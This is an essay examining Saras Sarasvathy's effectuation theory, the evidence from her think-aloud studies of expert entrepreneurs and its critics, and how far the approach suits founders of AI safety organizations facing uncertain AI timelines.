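# Effectuation and the founding of AI safety organizations

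## What effectuation is and why AI safety founders might use it

Effectuation is a theory of how experienced entrepreneurs make decisions when they cannot predict the results. Saras Sarasvathy, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, coined the term and set out the theory in a 2001 journal article. In her account, expert founders begin with what they have, put in only what they can afford to lose, and let much of the venture be shaped by the people who join them and by unexpected events. She calls the opposite approach causal logic, in which founders set a goal, make forecasts, and then gather the best means of reaching it.

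Effectuation theory is about business founders. People who found AI safety organizations (nonprofits or companies whose main purpose is to reduce serious risks from advanced AI) seem to have a forecasting problem at least as bad. They do not know when very powerful AI will arrive or how hard it will be to make it act as intended. So effectuation might suit them, but it might also mislead them, since a business can change its purpose more freely than a safety organization can.

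Sarasvathy's usual illustration is cooking. In an interview with the University of Virginia, she described a causal cook who decides on a dish and then buys the ingredients. The effectual cook looks at what is in the kitchen and works out what it could become, and if a neighbour brings something unexpected, the whole dish may change. *How Saras Sarasvathy Rewrote the Rules of Entrepreneurship* (Glinska, 2026) quotes a version in which the causal cook is a corporate manager who has budgeted for Swedish meatballs and does not welcome surprises. The manager can choose among many ways of getting the meatballs made, but the dish itself is fixed.

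Both cooks are being sensible. Following the recipe works better if the guests have ordered meatballs and the shop is open. Glinska says both approaches have their place, but that only the effectual one suits the radical uncertainty of creating something new. Critics dispute claims like this, and the disagreement matters a lot to anyone deciding how to start an organization.

### Where the theory came from

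Sarasvathy founded ventures in Mumbai in the 1980s, including a lunch-delivery service and a business that made automatic controllers for water pumps. She then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Herbert Simon, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field of artificial intelligence. According to Glinska, she wanted to know how entrepreneurs who had survived "the school of hard knocks" make decisions when the future is inherently unpredictable.

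Sarasvathy's early research compared entrepreneurs with bankers. Andersson, Henrekson and colleagues (2022), in *Entreprenöriellt beslutsfattande*, a Swedish essay on her work, explain that the bankers focused on the outcomes they wanted and then tried to reduce the risk of the problem. Sarasvathy concluded that entrepreneurs generally don't like risk more than other people do, but see and handle it differently. Andersson and colleagues regard this research as a forerunner of effectuation. The theory grew out of a further study, in which she recorded expert founders thinking aloud about an imaginary start-up and noticed how little they trusted forecasts.

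"Causation and Effectuation" appeared in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2001. According to its abstract, reproduced in the *Effectuation Publications Library*, causation rests on a logic of prediction and effectuation on a logic of control. A large literature followed, though its size is unclear. The Darden School of Business's *Effectuation* page gives more than 700 peer-reviewed articles in one paragraph and over 2,000 in another.

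### Control without prediction

In *Effectuation* (2024), Sarasvathy argues that people can control some outcomes without predicting them, though most people assume that control depends on prediction. For example, someone who wants to stay dry can check the forecast before deciding whether to go out, or can always carry an umbrella and ignore the forecast.

She therefore treats prediction and control as two separate scales, which allows four kinds of strategy. Causal strategies rely heavily on prediction and little on control, while visionary strategies rely on both. Adaptive strategies rely on neither. An adaptive founder waits for the market to move and quickly follows it, in line with the Silicon Valley advice to stay "lean" and "agile". Effectual strategies rely on control and hardly at all on prediction. An effectual founder tries to settle part of the future by getting people to commit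 to it now.

All this matters most under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* appeared in 1921. It means uncertainty in which nobody can give probabilities to the outcomes. Sarasvathy explains it by comparing three urns:

- Under risk, the urn holds fifty green balls and fifty red ones. Nobody knows which colour will come out next, but everybody knows the odds.
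- Under ordinary uncertainty, the urn holds an unknown number of balls in an unknown number of colours. Repeated draws help. If seventy of the first hundred balls are green, the odds of green are probably somewhere near 70%, and calculation can start from there.
- Under Knightian uncertainty, the urn holds random objects of any kind, and a thousand draws leave the drawer no closer to knowing what is in it.

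The standard tool of causal planning is expected return, the sum of possible gains and losses, each weighted by its probability (*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ and so on, where *p* is an outcome's probability and *v* its value). Anyone can calculate it for the red and green balls. Under ordinary uncertainty, a founder can calculate it after enough draws. With the urn of random objects, a founder can't calculate it, because the probabilities are unknown and nobody can list the values of outcomes that nobody has thought of.

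Sarasvathy adds that founders often lack a clear goal even when they have aspirations, and that they cannot tell in advance which information will be relevant. She also concedes that the experts she studied may "overlearn" the lesson that forecasts fail and refuse to forecast where forecasting would work.

### Five principles and the cycle they form

The think-aloud study yielded five rules of thumb, which have since acquired folksy names. (A crazy quilt is a patchwork sewn from whatever scraps are to hand, without a set pattern.)

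| Principle | What the effectual founder does | What the causal planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Bird in hand | Starts from means: who they are, what they know, whom they know | Starts from a defined goal or a predicted opportunity |
| Affordable loss | Puts in no more than they are able and willing to lose | Picks the option with the highest expected return |
| Crazy quilt | Works with anyone who commits real resources | Works out which partners the plan needs and pursues them |
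| Lemonade | Looks for a use for surprises, good or bad | Tries to avoid surprises |
| Pilot in the plane | Treats the future as something people make | Treats the future as the product of outside trends |

Sarasvathy used several of these principles in her lunch business, years before she had names for them. She could not afford the restaurant she wanted, but she could cook, so she delivered lunches. As Glinska tells it, she did not advertise; she talked to her customers and always asked them for something more, such as an introduction to colleagues or access to another office. The business did well until she hired someone to make the deliveries, and orders collapsed. Her customers had been buying her conversation along with the food. A market survey of lunch prices would not have revealed this, and a founder following the lemonade principle would ask what else she could build on it.

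The principles fit together as a cycle. The founder looks over her means, thinks of things she could do with them, and discards any that would risk losing more than she could accept. Then she talks to people. Many of these conversations lead nowhere, in which case *The Five Principles of Effectuation*, a guide for practitioners, treats the idea as on hold. But sometimes the other person makes a commitment, putting in money, time or another resource before the venture has settled its goal.

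A commitment brings new means, because the partner has skills and contacts too, and new goals, because the partner wants something, which narrows what the venture can become. Suppose the cook's neighbour brings a bag of rice, stays for dinner, and does not eat meat. The cook now has more ingredients but fewer possible dishes. Sarasvathy describes these two effects as an expanding cycle of resources and a converging cycle of constraints. A contingency, or unexpected event, also opens some possibilities and closes others. The founder then takes stock again and repeats the process until the venture has a definite shape or the people in it reach their limits and leave.

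Sarasvathy claims that founders who work this way lose less when they fail, and that their successes are likely to be more novel. The first claim is close to true by definition, provided founders stop at the limit they set on losses. The second is empirical and needs evidence.

Even the first has a gap, as her pump business shows. The controllers left out a critical step in the pumps' operation, and the equipment burned out in every building that had installed them. Whatever loss she and her partner had decided they could afford, the residents who woke up without water had not agreed to one. An affordable-loss limit covers the people who put something into a venture, but not others whom the venture can hurt.

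### AI safety organizations and why they are hard to plan

Some AI safety organizations research alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as intended. Others test models for dangerous behaviour, work on policy, or try to prevent misuse. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, an older survey of the field, covers misuse and systemic risks as well as alignment, and begins by acknowledging that people still do not know how to make AI development generally safe.

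They also differ in legal form, which largely determines their funding sources. Nonprofits live mainly on grants. A new one may begin under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money on its behalf. Companies sell products or services and can take money from venture investors. A directory for founders on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the field's discussion, lists grantmakers, investors, and some funders that do both. Metaplanet, founded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, buys stakes in technology companies and also makes grants to projects that do not suit investors. Anthropic, which develops advanced AI, backs the Anthology Fund. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen introduces Surplus, his incubator for software projects in AI safety and effective altruism.

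These backers already apply both causal and effectual logic, whether or not they use Sarasvathy's terms. Atlas Computing says it identifies problems that nobody owns, drafts milestones, finds early funders and then recruits an expert to lead the project. This is causal logic, because it chooses the goal first and then gathers the means. Catalyze Impact and the Constellation Incubator accept founders who do not have an idea yet, so they start with the person, as the bird-in-hand principle does.

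One main reason it is difficult to plan backwards from a goal in this field is that forecasters disagree widely about timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. A founder who wants to train new safety researchers might need three years to do it. If very powerful AI arrives in two years, the programme will produce nobody in time, but if it arrives in fifteen, the programme could be among the best things a donor can fund.

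The other reason is alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably act as intended. If ordinary testing and correction are enough, a company that sells good tests does a large part of the job. Otherwise, the same tests might reassure people about systems that remain dangerous, and the money spent on them would do more good in basic research. The two unknowns also interact. A ten-year research programme is worth most if the problem is hard and there is a long time to solve it, and a founder doesn't know whether either is true.

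Some founders pick a forecast and commit to it. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson argues for doing safety work as a company backed by Y Combinator, an investor in very young start-ups. He thinks the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within five years is high enough to act as if it will happen. Others shorten their list of options and then stop trying to rank them. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose career advice is to collect several options that all seem as if they could be the best, then choose by personal fit. This advice is partly effectual because the choice depends on who you are, but only among options already judged on their impact.

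Effectuation may also help founders who struggle to begin. *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety Project* (Brinkman and plex, 2026) lists never getting started first among the ways such projects fail, because it is hard to work out how to do something useful and so many people do not try. It also describes a founder who launches a tool, has twelve users six months later, and keeps adding features. Effectuation can help both by giving the first founder a step to take this week and prompting the second to ask who has committed anything to the project.

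Effectuation fits AI safety organizations least well on goals. In Sarasvathy's cycle the goal emerges from whoever joins, which is fine for a restaurant, but an AI safety organization has a purpose that its partners should not be able to bargain away. Her distinction between aspirations and goals helps up to a point. "Reduce serious risk from AI" is an aspiration, and it leaves open what to make, for whom, and in what legal form. A founder could keep the aspiration fixed and let the rest change, though this might not hold up once a partner with money wants something slightly different. Thibodeau (2025), in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, raised a similar question about Coordinal Research, his own project to automate safety research. He wondered whether it should be a nonprofit or a company, and whether a start-up that works on core safety problems does net harm if it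 also brings powerful AI slightly closer. By May 2026 the LessWrong directory included a postmortem of Coordinal.

Nobody appears to have published an application of effectuation to AI safety organizations; web, preprint and news searches in October 2026 found none. The closest work is only loosely related. *Digital Co-Founders* (2025) mentions effectuation as a good match for people who run one-person businesses with the help of AI tools. A publication list from the Darden School of Business includes a 2019 article by Sarasvathy and Ramesh on an effectual model of collective action for sustainability problems, which at least concerns a public good. In her lecture on receiving the Global Award for Entrepreneurship Research in 2022, Sarasvathy said that the method can help "tackle large societal problems".

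The case for effectuation in AI safety therefore combines separate literatures, and conclusions from one may not apply in another. A commercial founder finds out fairly soon whether customers will pay. But the people an AI safety organization means to protect mostly do not pay for it, and its success would consist largely of disasters that do not happen.

### Two researchers and $150,000

As a hypothetical example, two researchers are thinking of starting an organization. They know how to test AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They give an agent a task, watch what it does, and record when it exceeds its permissions. They have $150,000 in joint savings, and their living and work expenses total $10,000 a month.

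Founders who reason causally begin with a goal, such as becoming the outside tester that AI developers hire before each release. They then need to forecast how many developers will pay, whether those developers will prefer to do the testing themselves, whether a law will require outside tests, and whether any of this will happen before the AI systems they worry about exist. They use these forecasts to plan a staff and a budget, then look for an investor or a grant to match.

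If the two founders reason effectually, they ask what they could do this month with the skills and contacts they already have, and who might want it enough to contribute to it. They may end up running a testing company or a nonprofit, or working for someone they met along the way. Their savings would last fifteen months without any income, but they have not yet discussed whether they are willing to spend all of them.

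## Weighing the studies of expert entrepreneurs

If the two researchers follow Sarasvathy's principles, they will be copying 27 business founders whom she recorded in 1997. She and her colleagues later compared these founders with students and then with corporate executives, but they used the same 27 founders both times. So the advice depends a good deal on who those founders were and what she asked them to do.

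### Thirty founders and an imaginary game

Sarasvathy defined expertise strictly. Her subjects had to have founded at least one company, worked full time as founders for at least ten years, and helped take a company public. She took names from a venture capitalist's list of the hundred most successful entrepreneurs of 1960 to 1985 and from the national winners of an Ernst & Young award, and wrote to 245 people. Fifty-five letters came back undelivered, and 45 people agreed to take part.

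She then spent several months travelling across 17 US states to meet 30 of them. Their companies ranged in size from $200 million to $6.5 billion and worked in industries including railroads, steel, teddy bears and biotechnology. She describes the trip in *What Makes Entrepreneurs Entrepreneurial?*, an essay on the site of the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures.

Sarasvathy's results cover 27 of the 30 entrepreneurs. Two found the exercise too difficult and gave an interview instead, and a third insisted on reading all the problems before answering any, so his answers could not be compared with the others'. She kept the other 15 volunteers for a later study, because by about the twentieth recording she was hearing the same things repeatedly.

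Each founder worked through the same ten decisions about turning the same product into a company, thinking aloud throughout. Psychologists use this method because people who explain a decision afterwards tend to make their reasoning sound neater than it was. The product was an imaginary computer game called Venturing, in which the player starts a business. Sarasvathy chose a game about entrepreneurship because founders from industries as different as railroads and ice cream would all understand it.

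For example, one founder, whom she calls E5, had recently published a business book, so he chose its readers as his first customers and said he would start by asking his publisher for leads. He doubted that the game could ever support a huge company. Then he thought of versions about getting promoted inside a large firm, graduating near the top of the class, negotiation, and sales, until his market was any organization that has to teach something technical. By the end he could imagine a company worth several hundred million dollars, though he had not estimated the demand for any of these versions.

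To measure how common this was, Sarasvathy divided the founders' answers to one question, about what market research they would do, into 235 separate points. She and an independent coder classified 24 points as analysis (such as surveys or hiring a research firm), 35 as trial and revision (such as test marketing), and the remaining 176, or 75%, as what she called effectuation. They disagreed on only 22 points.

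Sarasvathy's *Effectual Reasoning in Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports the result people usually quote, that over 63% of the subjects used effectuation more than 75% of the time. Her subject-by-subject tally for the market-research question doesn't match this, with 13 of the 27 founders (48%) above 75% and one more exactly on it. Her own summary of the tally reverses the percentages, with 74% of the subjects making roughly 63% or more of their points in the effectual category. The two figures may have been swapped at some stage, or the quoted result may draw on other problems too. Sarasvathy (2014) gives it as 63% of the sample for "about 75% of the time". Whichever version is right, most of the founders avoided market research and four relied on it.

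The effectuation category is also looser than it sounds. Sarasvathy knew of no theory of how people decide under Knightian uncertainty, so she used this category for whatever did not fit the other two, then looked for what its contents had in common. Her coding rules counted both gut feeling and plain disbelief in market research as effectuation. The 75% is therefore a good measure of how little these founders trusted market research, but a poor measure of how closely they followed the five principles.

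She did test the pattern on a second problem, in which the founders received market data and had to choose a group of customers, a price and a sales channel. A causal planner would have picked adults, the largest segment at about $4 billion, and charged $100 to $150. Only seven of the 27 chose adults, and only four chose that price range. Thirteen named no segment and instead picked a channel or a partner.

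Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The effectual prediction was that founders might choose any price, so no answer could have counted against it. Founders who targeted children or schools also counted as effectual because they hadn't targeted adults. The evidence on sales channels is stronger. Sarasvathy predicted that founders would choose the cheapest channel, the internet, and 12 did, while another 11 went straight to a customer who could also become a partner.

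The most convincing evidence in the original study is probably that none of the 27 entrepreneurs tried to work out what the game might earn or how much it would be ideal to invest, and that 23 wanted to spend nothing on getting it to market or to stay within the imaginary $30,000 they had started with.

### The same game with students and executives

A pattern among experts means little without a comparison group. In *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, Dew, Read, Sarasvathy et al. (2009) gave the Venturing problems to 37 MBA students, most of whom had worked for years in large organizations and had never founded anything.

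| | 27 expert founders | 37 MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct markets they identified for the game | 28 | 12 |
| People who said they did not believe the market data | 15 | 2 |
| Mentions of cost or available money | 108 | 27 |
| Mentions of partnerships | 21 | 5 |
| Remarks about the business beyond the question asked | 123 | 5 |
| Appeals to intuition or gut feeling | 9 | 6 |

The figures on disbelief come from the paper's running text. Its table of results gives 14 and 3, but the difference is unimportant. The bottom row covers gut feeling, which matters more because the original coding counted it as one form of effectuation. The experts hardly ever appealed to it, about as rarely as the students did, so they were not just guessing instead of doing market research.

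The experts and students also differed in how they planned to sell the game. Six experts and eight students wanted to sell it directly. All eight students planned to recruit a sales force, while three of the six experts said they would do the selling themselves. One founder said he would "just go try to sell it" before he had made the product.

The experts talked more than the students, which inflates the raw counts of how often they mentioned each topic. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the experts brought up money about four times each on average and the students less than once.

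Dew and colleagues also combined each person's answers into a single score, and their plot of the scores shows little overlap between the two groups. *Effectual entrepreneurial expertise* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2007) had reported a similar gap, apparently from the same recordings, with 89% of the experts using effectuation more than causation and 81% of the students doing the opposite. The combined scores deserve less attention than the individual counts. They included only questions on which the groups had already differed, and gave a point for answering like an expert, so the groups were bound to separate to some extent.

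The comparison does not show why the groups differed. The students were aged between 26 and 46 and the experts between 40 and 82, so some of the gap could come from age or generation. MBA courses also teach market segmentation and expected returns. Dew and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conjecture that MBA training accounts for the students' approach, because they thought inexperience alone could not produce so stark a contrast. If they are right, the experts may be less unusual than they seem. Ordinary people with no business training might also start from whom they know and worry about the money, but nobody tested such people on the same tasks.

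Dew, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, used a better comparison group of 34 executives, who had spent an average of almost 15 years in large organizations. Most of them (85%) had never been part of a start-up. The founders appear to be the original 27 again.

The executives based decisions on market size or share an average of 1.85 times each, compared with 0.41 for the founders. Twenty-six executives and seven founders chose a sales channel to fit a segment they had already picked. Thirteen founders and three executives reasoned from their own skills, contacts or interests. The founders also thought of more markets outside the scenario, an average of 2.37 each compared with 1.59 for the executives. The paper treats this difference as significant, although its *p*-value of 0.054 just misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

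This comparison does not involve MBA students, but age may still confound it, because the executives were 41 on average and the founders 55. Under the 2018 coding, 14 of the 27 founders never reasoned from their own means, and 12 never brought up a partnership. In Sarasvathy's original analysis, 21 of the 27 had picked a strategic partner as their first customer. Both analyses used the same recordings, so the share of experts who think effectually seems to depend heavily on the coding rules. For at least two of the five principles, it is fair to say that about half the founders used each one, a larger share than in other groups.

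In their 2018 paper, Dew and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in general. They think the executives' method fits stable markets, and concede that partners can push a venture in directions that harm it.

### Who is missing from the sample

Sarasvathy considered three possible control groups when she designed the original study: novices, experts in other fields, and founders who had failed. The MBA students later served as the novices and the executives as the experts in other fields, but nobody in this line of work has used failed founders as a control group.

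She reasoned that expertise and success are different things. A grandmaster can lose a chess tournament, and an expert founder can start a company that fails, as several of her subjects had done. The distinction is sensible, but her sample was still biased toward success because she recruited her experts from lists of successful people.

Studies of expert entrepreneurs could easily suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a method by looking only at those who succeeded with it. Suppose that 9,000 founders work effectually and 1,000 plan carefully, and that 1% of the first group and 3% of the second take a company public. That makes 90 effectual founders and 30 planners, so someone who interviews all of them will find that 75% are effectual, even though the planners succeeded at three times the rate. These numbers are invented, and effectual founders could be the ones who do better,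 but recordings of the winners can't show which group does. Finding out whether effectual ventures perform better requires studies that follow the ventures themselves.

The sample is narrow in other ways. All 27 entrepreneurs were men, 90% were American, and two-thirds had graduate degrees. Sarasvathy notes that women made up less than half of one percent of the people who met her criteria, so the sample does match the pool. But that doesn't show whether the method would work for people outside the pool.

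The imaginary product was a game about starting companies, which the experts had spent their lives doing. They had anecdotes, contacts and opinions that bore directly on it, and the students had few. The experts might have had fewer "means" to draw on if the product had been a new kind of valve. No money was at stake either, and what people say about an imaginary business may not match what they do in a real one. One of the 27 experts recalled that he had once ordered his staff not to think about competitors, then added that the company now does a lot of competitive research.

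Dew and colleagues also left surprises out of the sessions to keep the exercise short, and they acknowledge that they could not measure whether anyone would make use of an unexpected event. The sessions therefore did not test the lemonade principle, perhaps the most attractive of the five to people working on AI. They only partly tested the bird-in-hand principle, because the 2009 coding could measure whether people drew on their own experience, but there was too little data on whom they knew or who they were.

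### The dispute over whether effectuation is a theory

Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015) went beyond complaints about evidence and questioned whether effectuation explains anything. Their paper, *Effectuation as Ineffectual?*, is the best-known attack on the theory and judges it against twelve criteria in three stages. The "Experience" stage covers whether a theory builds on earlier work and on sound observation. "Explain" covers what the theory includes, how those things affect each other, where it applies, whether it has any stable states, what it predicts, and whether its assumptions and logic hold up. "Establish" covers whether researchers can test it, whether it has spread, and whether practitioners can use it.

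Arend and colleagues found that effectuation failed one of the twelve criteria outright and partially failed eight, and they could not decide on the other three.

Arend and colleagues' objections to the sample overlap with those above. They add that Sarasvathy left 15 willing founders unrecorded, which seems a minor fault because the answers had begun to repeat. They also cite a stronger objection from the psychologist Robert Baron, who argues that expertise in the technical sense requires deliberate practice, meaning sustained effort on tasks chosen to improve a skill. Pianists and chess players do this, but it isn't obvious that anyone practises founding companies in the same way, and Dew and colleagues themselves call the question open. If founders don't, "expert" may just mean "successful several times", which would again raise the problem of survivorship bias. Arend and colleagues also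 praise Sarasvathy for using several coders and for forming her hypotheses on one problem and testing them on another.

They complain that much of effectuation is old. Researchers had already written about making do with the resources at hand, running small experiments and limiting losses. This matters for academic credit but hardly matters to a founder, who can use a good idea no matter who had it first.

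The objection about competition holds up better, and it applies outside business too. Arend and colleagues say that effectuation leaves out rivals and substitutes, and assumes that whatever founders make with their partners will be worth more than it costs. Twenty of the 27 experts did dismiss competitors as irrelevant at the start. But a partner's commitment shows only that one person wants the thing today. Someone else may make a better version next year, and nothing in the cycle of means and commitments prompts the founder to check.

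Arend and colleagues also criticize the idea of control without prediction. They argue that a driver can't control a car without constantly predicting where it is going. Sarasvathy's own example of the umbrella has the same weakness, because a person who always carries one has stopped forecasting the weather but still predicts that umbrellas keep off rain. Arend and colleagues suggest that Sarasvathy may mean "local" predictability, where founders trust their expectations about the immediate results of their own actions but distrust those about the wider world. That version of the principle makes good sense, but it is less radical because a founder still needs to be right about what her own work does.

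They make a similar complaint about affordable loss. A founder can limit how much she invests but not how much a court might award against the company, so in an unpredictable world she does not really know the most she can lose. Sarasvathy's burnt-out water pumps are a small example.

The most philosophical criticism of effectuation is that it is a tautology. Critics argue that when the future is uncertain and resources are scarce, the only rational thing to do is gather information, stay flexible, conserve what you have and look for more. On this view, effectuation describes people doing this in those conditions, so no observation could refute it.

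The think-aloud studies partly answer the charge that effectuation is a truism. The students and executives faced the same imaginary product with the same information as the experts, and most of them responded differently. Either they misjudged how uncertain the situation was, or more than one response to it is reasonable. In both cases the experts' behaviour was a finding. The charge does hold in places, such as the prediction that allowed any price. Arend and colleagues are also right that "effectuation" bundles several habits together. They cite a survey test in which the best statistical models needed at least two separate factors, which suggests that a founder can have one habit without the others.

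In 2016 the *Academy of Management Review* printed several replies to the critique it had published. The main objection, made by Garud and Gehman among others, was that the twelve criteria suit theories that explain why one firm does better than another by pointing to measurable differences between them. Effectuation, they argued, is a process theory, which describes how something unfolds over time. Sarasvathy and her regular co-authors also defended it as an application of pragmatism, the philosophy that judges ideas by what happens when people act on them. Arend and colleagues replied that effectuation was neither pragmatist nor a proper process theory, and remained ineffectual.

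The defenders are right about some criteria. The 2015 assessment failed effectuation outright on only one, for having no stable states. That is an odd requirement for a theory of how new ventures change, and even so, the effectual cycle does end when the venture takes a definite shape. But a process theory still has to explain why the process works. Arend and colleagues point out that more resources might help a founder or make her less inventive, and effectuation offers no way to tell which, though the answer matters to a founder deciding whether to take a large grant early on.

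Kitching and Rouse have since raised a different objection, which also holds. They argue that effectuation overstates individual agency, the power of people to bring about what they choose, and neglects the social conditions that shape who gets to choose. Founders who start from "whom you know" do not start equally, because some know investors and others don't. The think-aloud studies could not have detected this, because every expert in them had already taken a company public and all received the same imaginary endowment. A founder's willingness to begin from her means does not show that those means are enough.

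A narrower dispute concerns judgment. Economists who follow Knight hold that entrepreneurs act under uncertainty by using judgment, a capacity to form roughly correct views where calculation is impossible. Sarasvathy and Dew had presented effectuation as an opposing account, but by 2025 some judgment theorists denied that the two conflict. They see judgment more broadly, as a series of decisions rather than a single one, including which goals to hold, how to appraise possible actions, and whether the problem can be solved.

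This seems right, and it makes effectuation somewhat less appealing as a way to avoid hard thinking. A founder who follows the five principles knows what to look at, but she still has to judge which partner to accept, how much she can stand to lose, and whether a surprise is an opportunity or a warning.

### How AI safety founders differ from the experts

The 27 entrepreneurs had founded an average of 7.3 companies each over more than 21 years. Someone with that history could close a failing company early, keep the lessons and contacts, and start another. A researcher who thinks very powerful AI could arrive within a few years may have time for only one or two attempts. Keeping losses small still protects her savings, but she may never start the later ventures where she could use the lessons.

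A founder of an AI safety organization would also be learning with far less feedback than the experts got from their customers. This kind of expertise also transfers poorly to other domains. Dew and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon, whose skill in the operating room predicts nothing about how she will do in a grocery store. Nobody has spent twenty years founding AI safety organizations and finding out which ones worked, so the field has no experts of the kind Sarasvathy studied.

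The experts and first-time founders also differ in their contacts. Six of the 27 experts picked a business school professor they knew as their first customer. The two researchers with $150,000 might know engineers at an AI developer, which would be a very good start, or they might know only other researchers who like their idea but have no budget. First-time founders can't be as relaxed about whom they know as the experts could be.

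Competition works differently in AI safety. If another nonprofit is already testing AI agents well, that is good for the world and a reason for a founder to do something else. A founder who wants to reduce risk therefore needs to know what others are doing, even if she has no interest in beating them. The experts' indifference to competitors would be a bad habit for her to adopt.

She also isn't much like the people Sarasvathy and her colleagues compared with the experts. Many people who start AI safety organizations come from research, where they were trained to state a hypothesis and try to disprove it. The 1997 coding put this in a middle category with test marketing, and that category made up 15% of what the founders said. The two researchers would probably work this way. They might, for example, offer a trial agent test to ten developers, having decided beforehand how many must accept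 for them to continue. This is closer to the scientific approach taught to founders in later randomized trials than to anything most of the 27 proposed.

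## Deciding whether a venture depends on forecasts that cannot be trusted

The two researchers could offer ten developers a trial test next week. If they have a larger plan behind that offer, they should first find out how much of it depends on guesses. In an afternoon, they can list every prediction that must come true for the plan to work and note how accurate predictions of that kind have been. Then they can decide whether to rely on each prediction, hedge against its being wrong, or remove the plan's dependence on it.

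### Sorting the predictions in a plan

Suppose the researchers want to run a company that tests AI agents before each release. The plan needs enough developers to pay outsiders for tests next year, it needs the tests to work on next year's agents, and it needs an engineer who will join for a salary the company can afford. Say that each of these is 80% likely and that none affects the others. The chance that all three hold is

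0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

If a plan depends on three independent predictions that are each 80% likely, each one looks fairly safe, but the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. With five such predictions, the chance falls to about 33%. For three predictions to have a 75% chance of all being right, each would have to be about 91% likely.

Real predictions are seldom independent. If the three always came true or failed together, the plan would have an 80% chance of success, and if their failures never overlapped, it would have a 40% chance. So the researchers should look for events that could make two predictions fail at once. For example, a large developer might release a free testing tool, which would take away customers and make the researchers' own tests look out of date.

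They also need to ask where each 80% came from. Some predictions have a public record, such as published forecasts with dates attached. For others a founder can look at similar ventures, or at her own past guesses about how long work would take and who would pay for it. If there is no record at all, she has no reason to trust 80% over 60%. She can then sort the predictions:

- She relies on a prediction if others like it have usually come true, or if she can check it within weeks at little cost.
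- She hedges a prediction that is probably right but expensive to get wrong. The researchers could also offer their tests to companies that use agents. If this rescued the plan half the time when developers wouldn't pay, the first 80% would become 90% and the plan's chance would rise to about 58%.
- She designs around a prediction with a poor record or none. If the researchers do all the testing themselves, they no longer need to hire anyone, and the plan's chance rises from 51% to 64%.

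Designing a venture so that it doesn't depend on a prediction has a drawback, because two people can test fewer systems than three. A 51% chance is not a reason to drop the plan either, because an even chance of creating a test that every developer adopts could be worth more than certain success at making one that nobody needs.

Redesigning a venture cannot remove prediction altogether. Rapp, Olbrich and Packard (2025), in *A logic of entrepreneurial action without judgment?*, describe effectuation as a continuous series of smaller and more cautious predictions. A founder who emails a company is still predicting that someone there will answer, but she will know within a week and loses almost nothing if she is wrong.

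### How accurate a forecast has to be

Welter and Kim (2017), in *Effectuation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, tried to find the point at which planning starts to pay. They used an agent-based simulation, a computer program in which many simulated decision-makers follow fixed rules while the researchers compare the results. Herold (2023), in *Zur Simulation von Effectuation Prozessen*, a master's thesis in German, explains how the program works:

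1. Each simulated firm is a row of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to charge customers. Ten decisions would allow 1,024 different firms.
2. The program gives every possible row a payoff. A setting called K fixes how many other decisions affect the value of each one. If K is zero, a firm can improve each decision separately, and the payoffs form a landscape with a single hill. As K rises, the landscape gains more hills of different heights.
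3. Firms climb by changing one decision at a time to improve their payoff. A firm can get stuck on a low hill, where every single change makes things worse even though a higher hill exists elsewhere.
4. Causal firms plan a great deal and effectual firms plan little. Another setting, λ, controls how accurately a firm can predict where the highest point is.
5. Under what Welter and Kim call risk, the landscape stays still. Under uncertainty it shifts during the run, and a setting called τ runs from 0 (fully predictable) to 1 (fully uncertain).

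Welter and Kim found that effectual firms did better than causal ones, on both stable and changing landscapes, unless the founder could predict the future correctly more than 75% of the time. They suggest that effectuation suits both true uncertainty and other situations in which prediction is hard.

The 75% comes from the payoffs and rules in the program, so a founder should not use it as a pass mark. A much smaller landscape with invented numbers shows why. The two researchers face only two decisions, and each combination of choices has a payoff.

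| Charge developers? | Publish the results? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | No | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | No | 2 |

The firm begins as a free service that publishes everything, which has a payoff of 7. Changing either decision alone lowers the payoff to 3 or 2, so a firm that changes one thing at a time stays at 7. A planner tries to change both decisions at once to reach the best combination, which has a payoff of 9. A planner who misses it lands on one of the other three combinations at random, for an average payoff of 4. If the planner picks correctly with probability λ, the expected payoff is 9λ + 4(1 − λ), which exceeds 7 only when λ is above 60%.

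If the best payoff rises from 9 to 19 and nothing else changes, the planner needs to be right only 20% of the time. In general, the break-even accuracy is (*s* − *m*) / (*b* − *m*), where *s* is the payoff of staying put, *b* the best payoff and *m* the average payoff of a miss. A founder with a mediocre fallback and a huge possible success can reasonably follow a weak forecast, but she needs a much better forecast if a wrong plan would be ruinous.

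The simulation also leaves out much of effectuation. Herold notes that it doesn't directly model affordable loss or chance partnerships. The programmers fix the landscape in advance, and no firm can reshape it by winning commitments. A fixed landscape doesn't represent risk in Knight's sense either, since risk means known odds. For an AI safety organization, the most serious gap is probably in how the simulation treats feedback, because a simulated firm learns immediately whether a change has raised its payoff.

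Mauer, Wuebker and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction and control*, built a simulation that comes closer to Sarasvathy's account. In it, consumers want products with certain features, and suppliers make the products. Some suppliers gather information from consumers and adjust their product to match. Others ask fellow suppliers to commit resources to making something together, without trying to predict demand. Each supplier is scored on market fit, the percentage of consumers whose wishes match its product.

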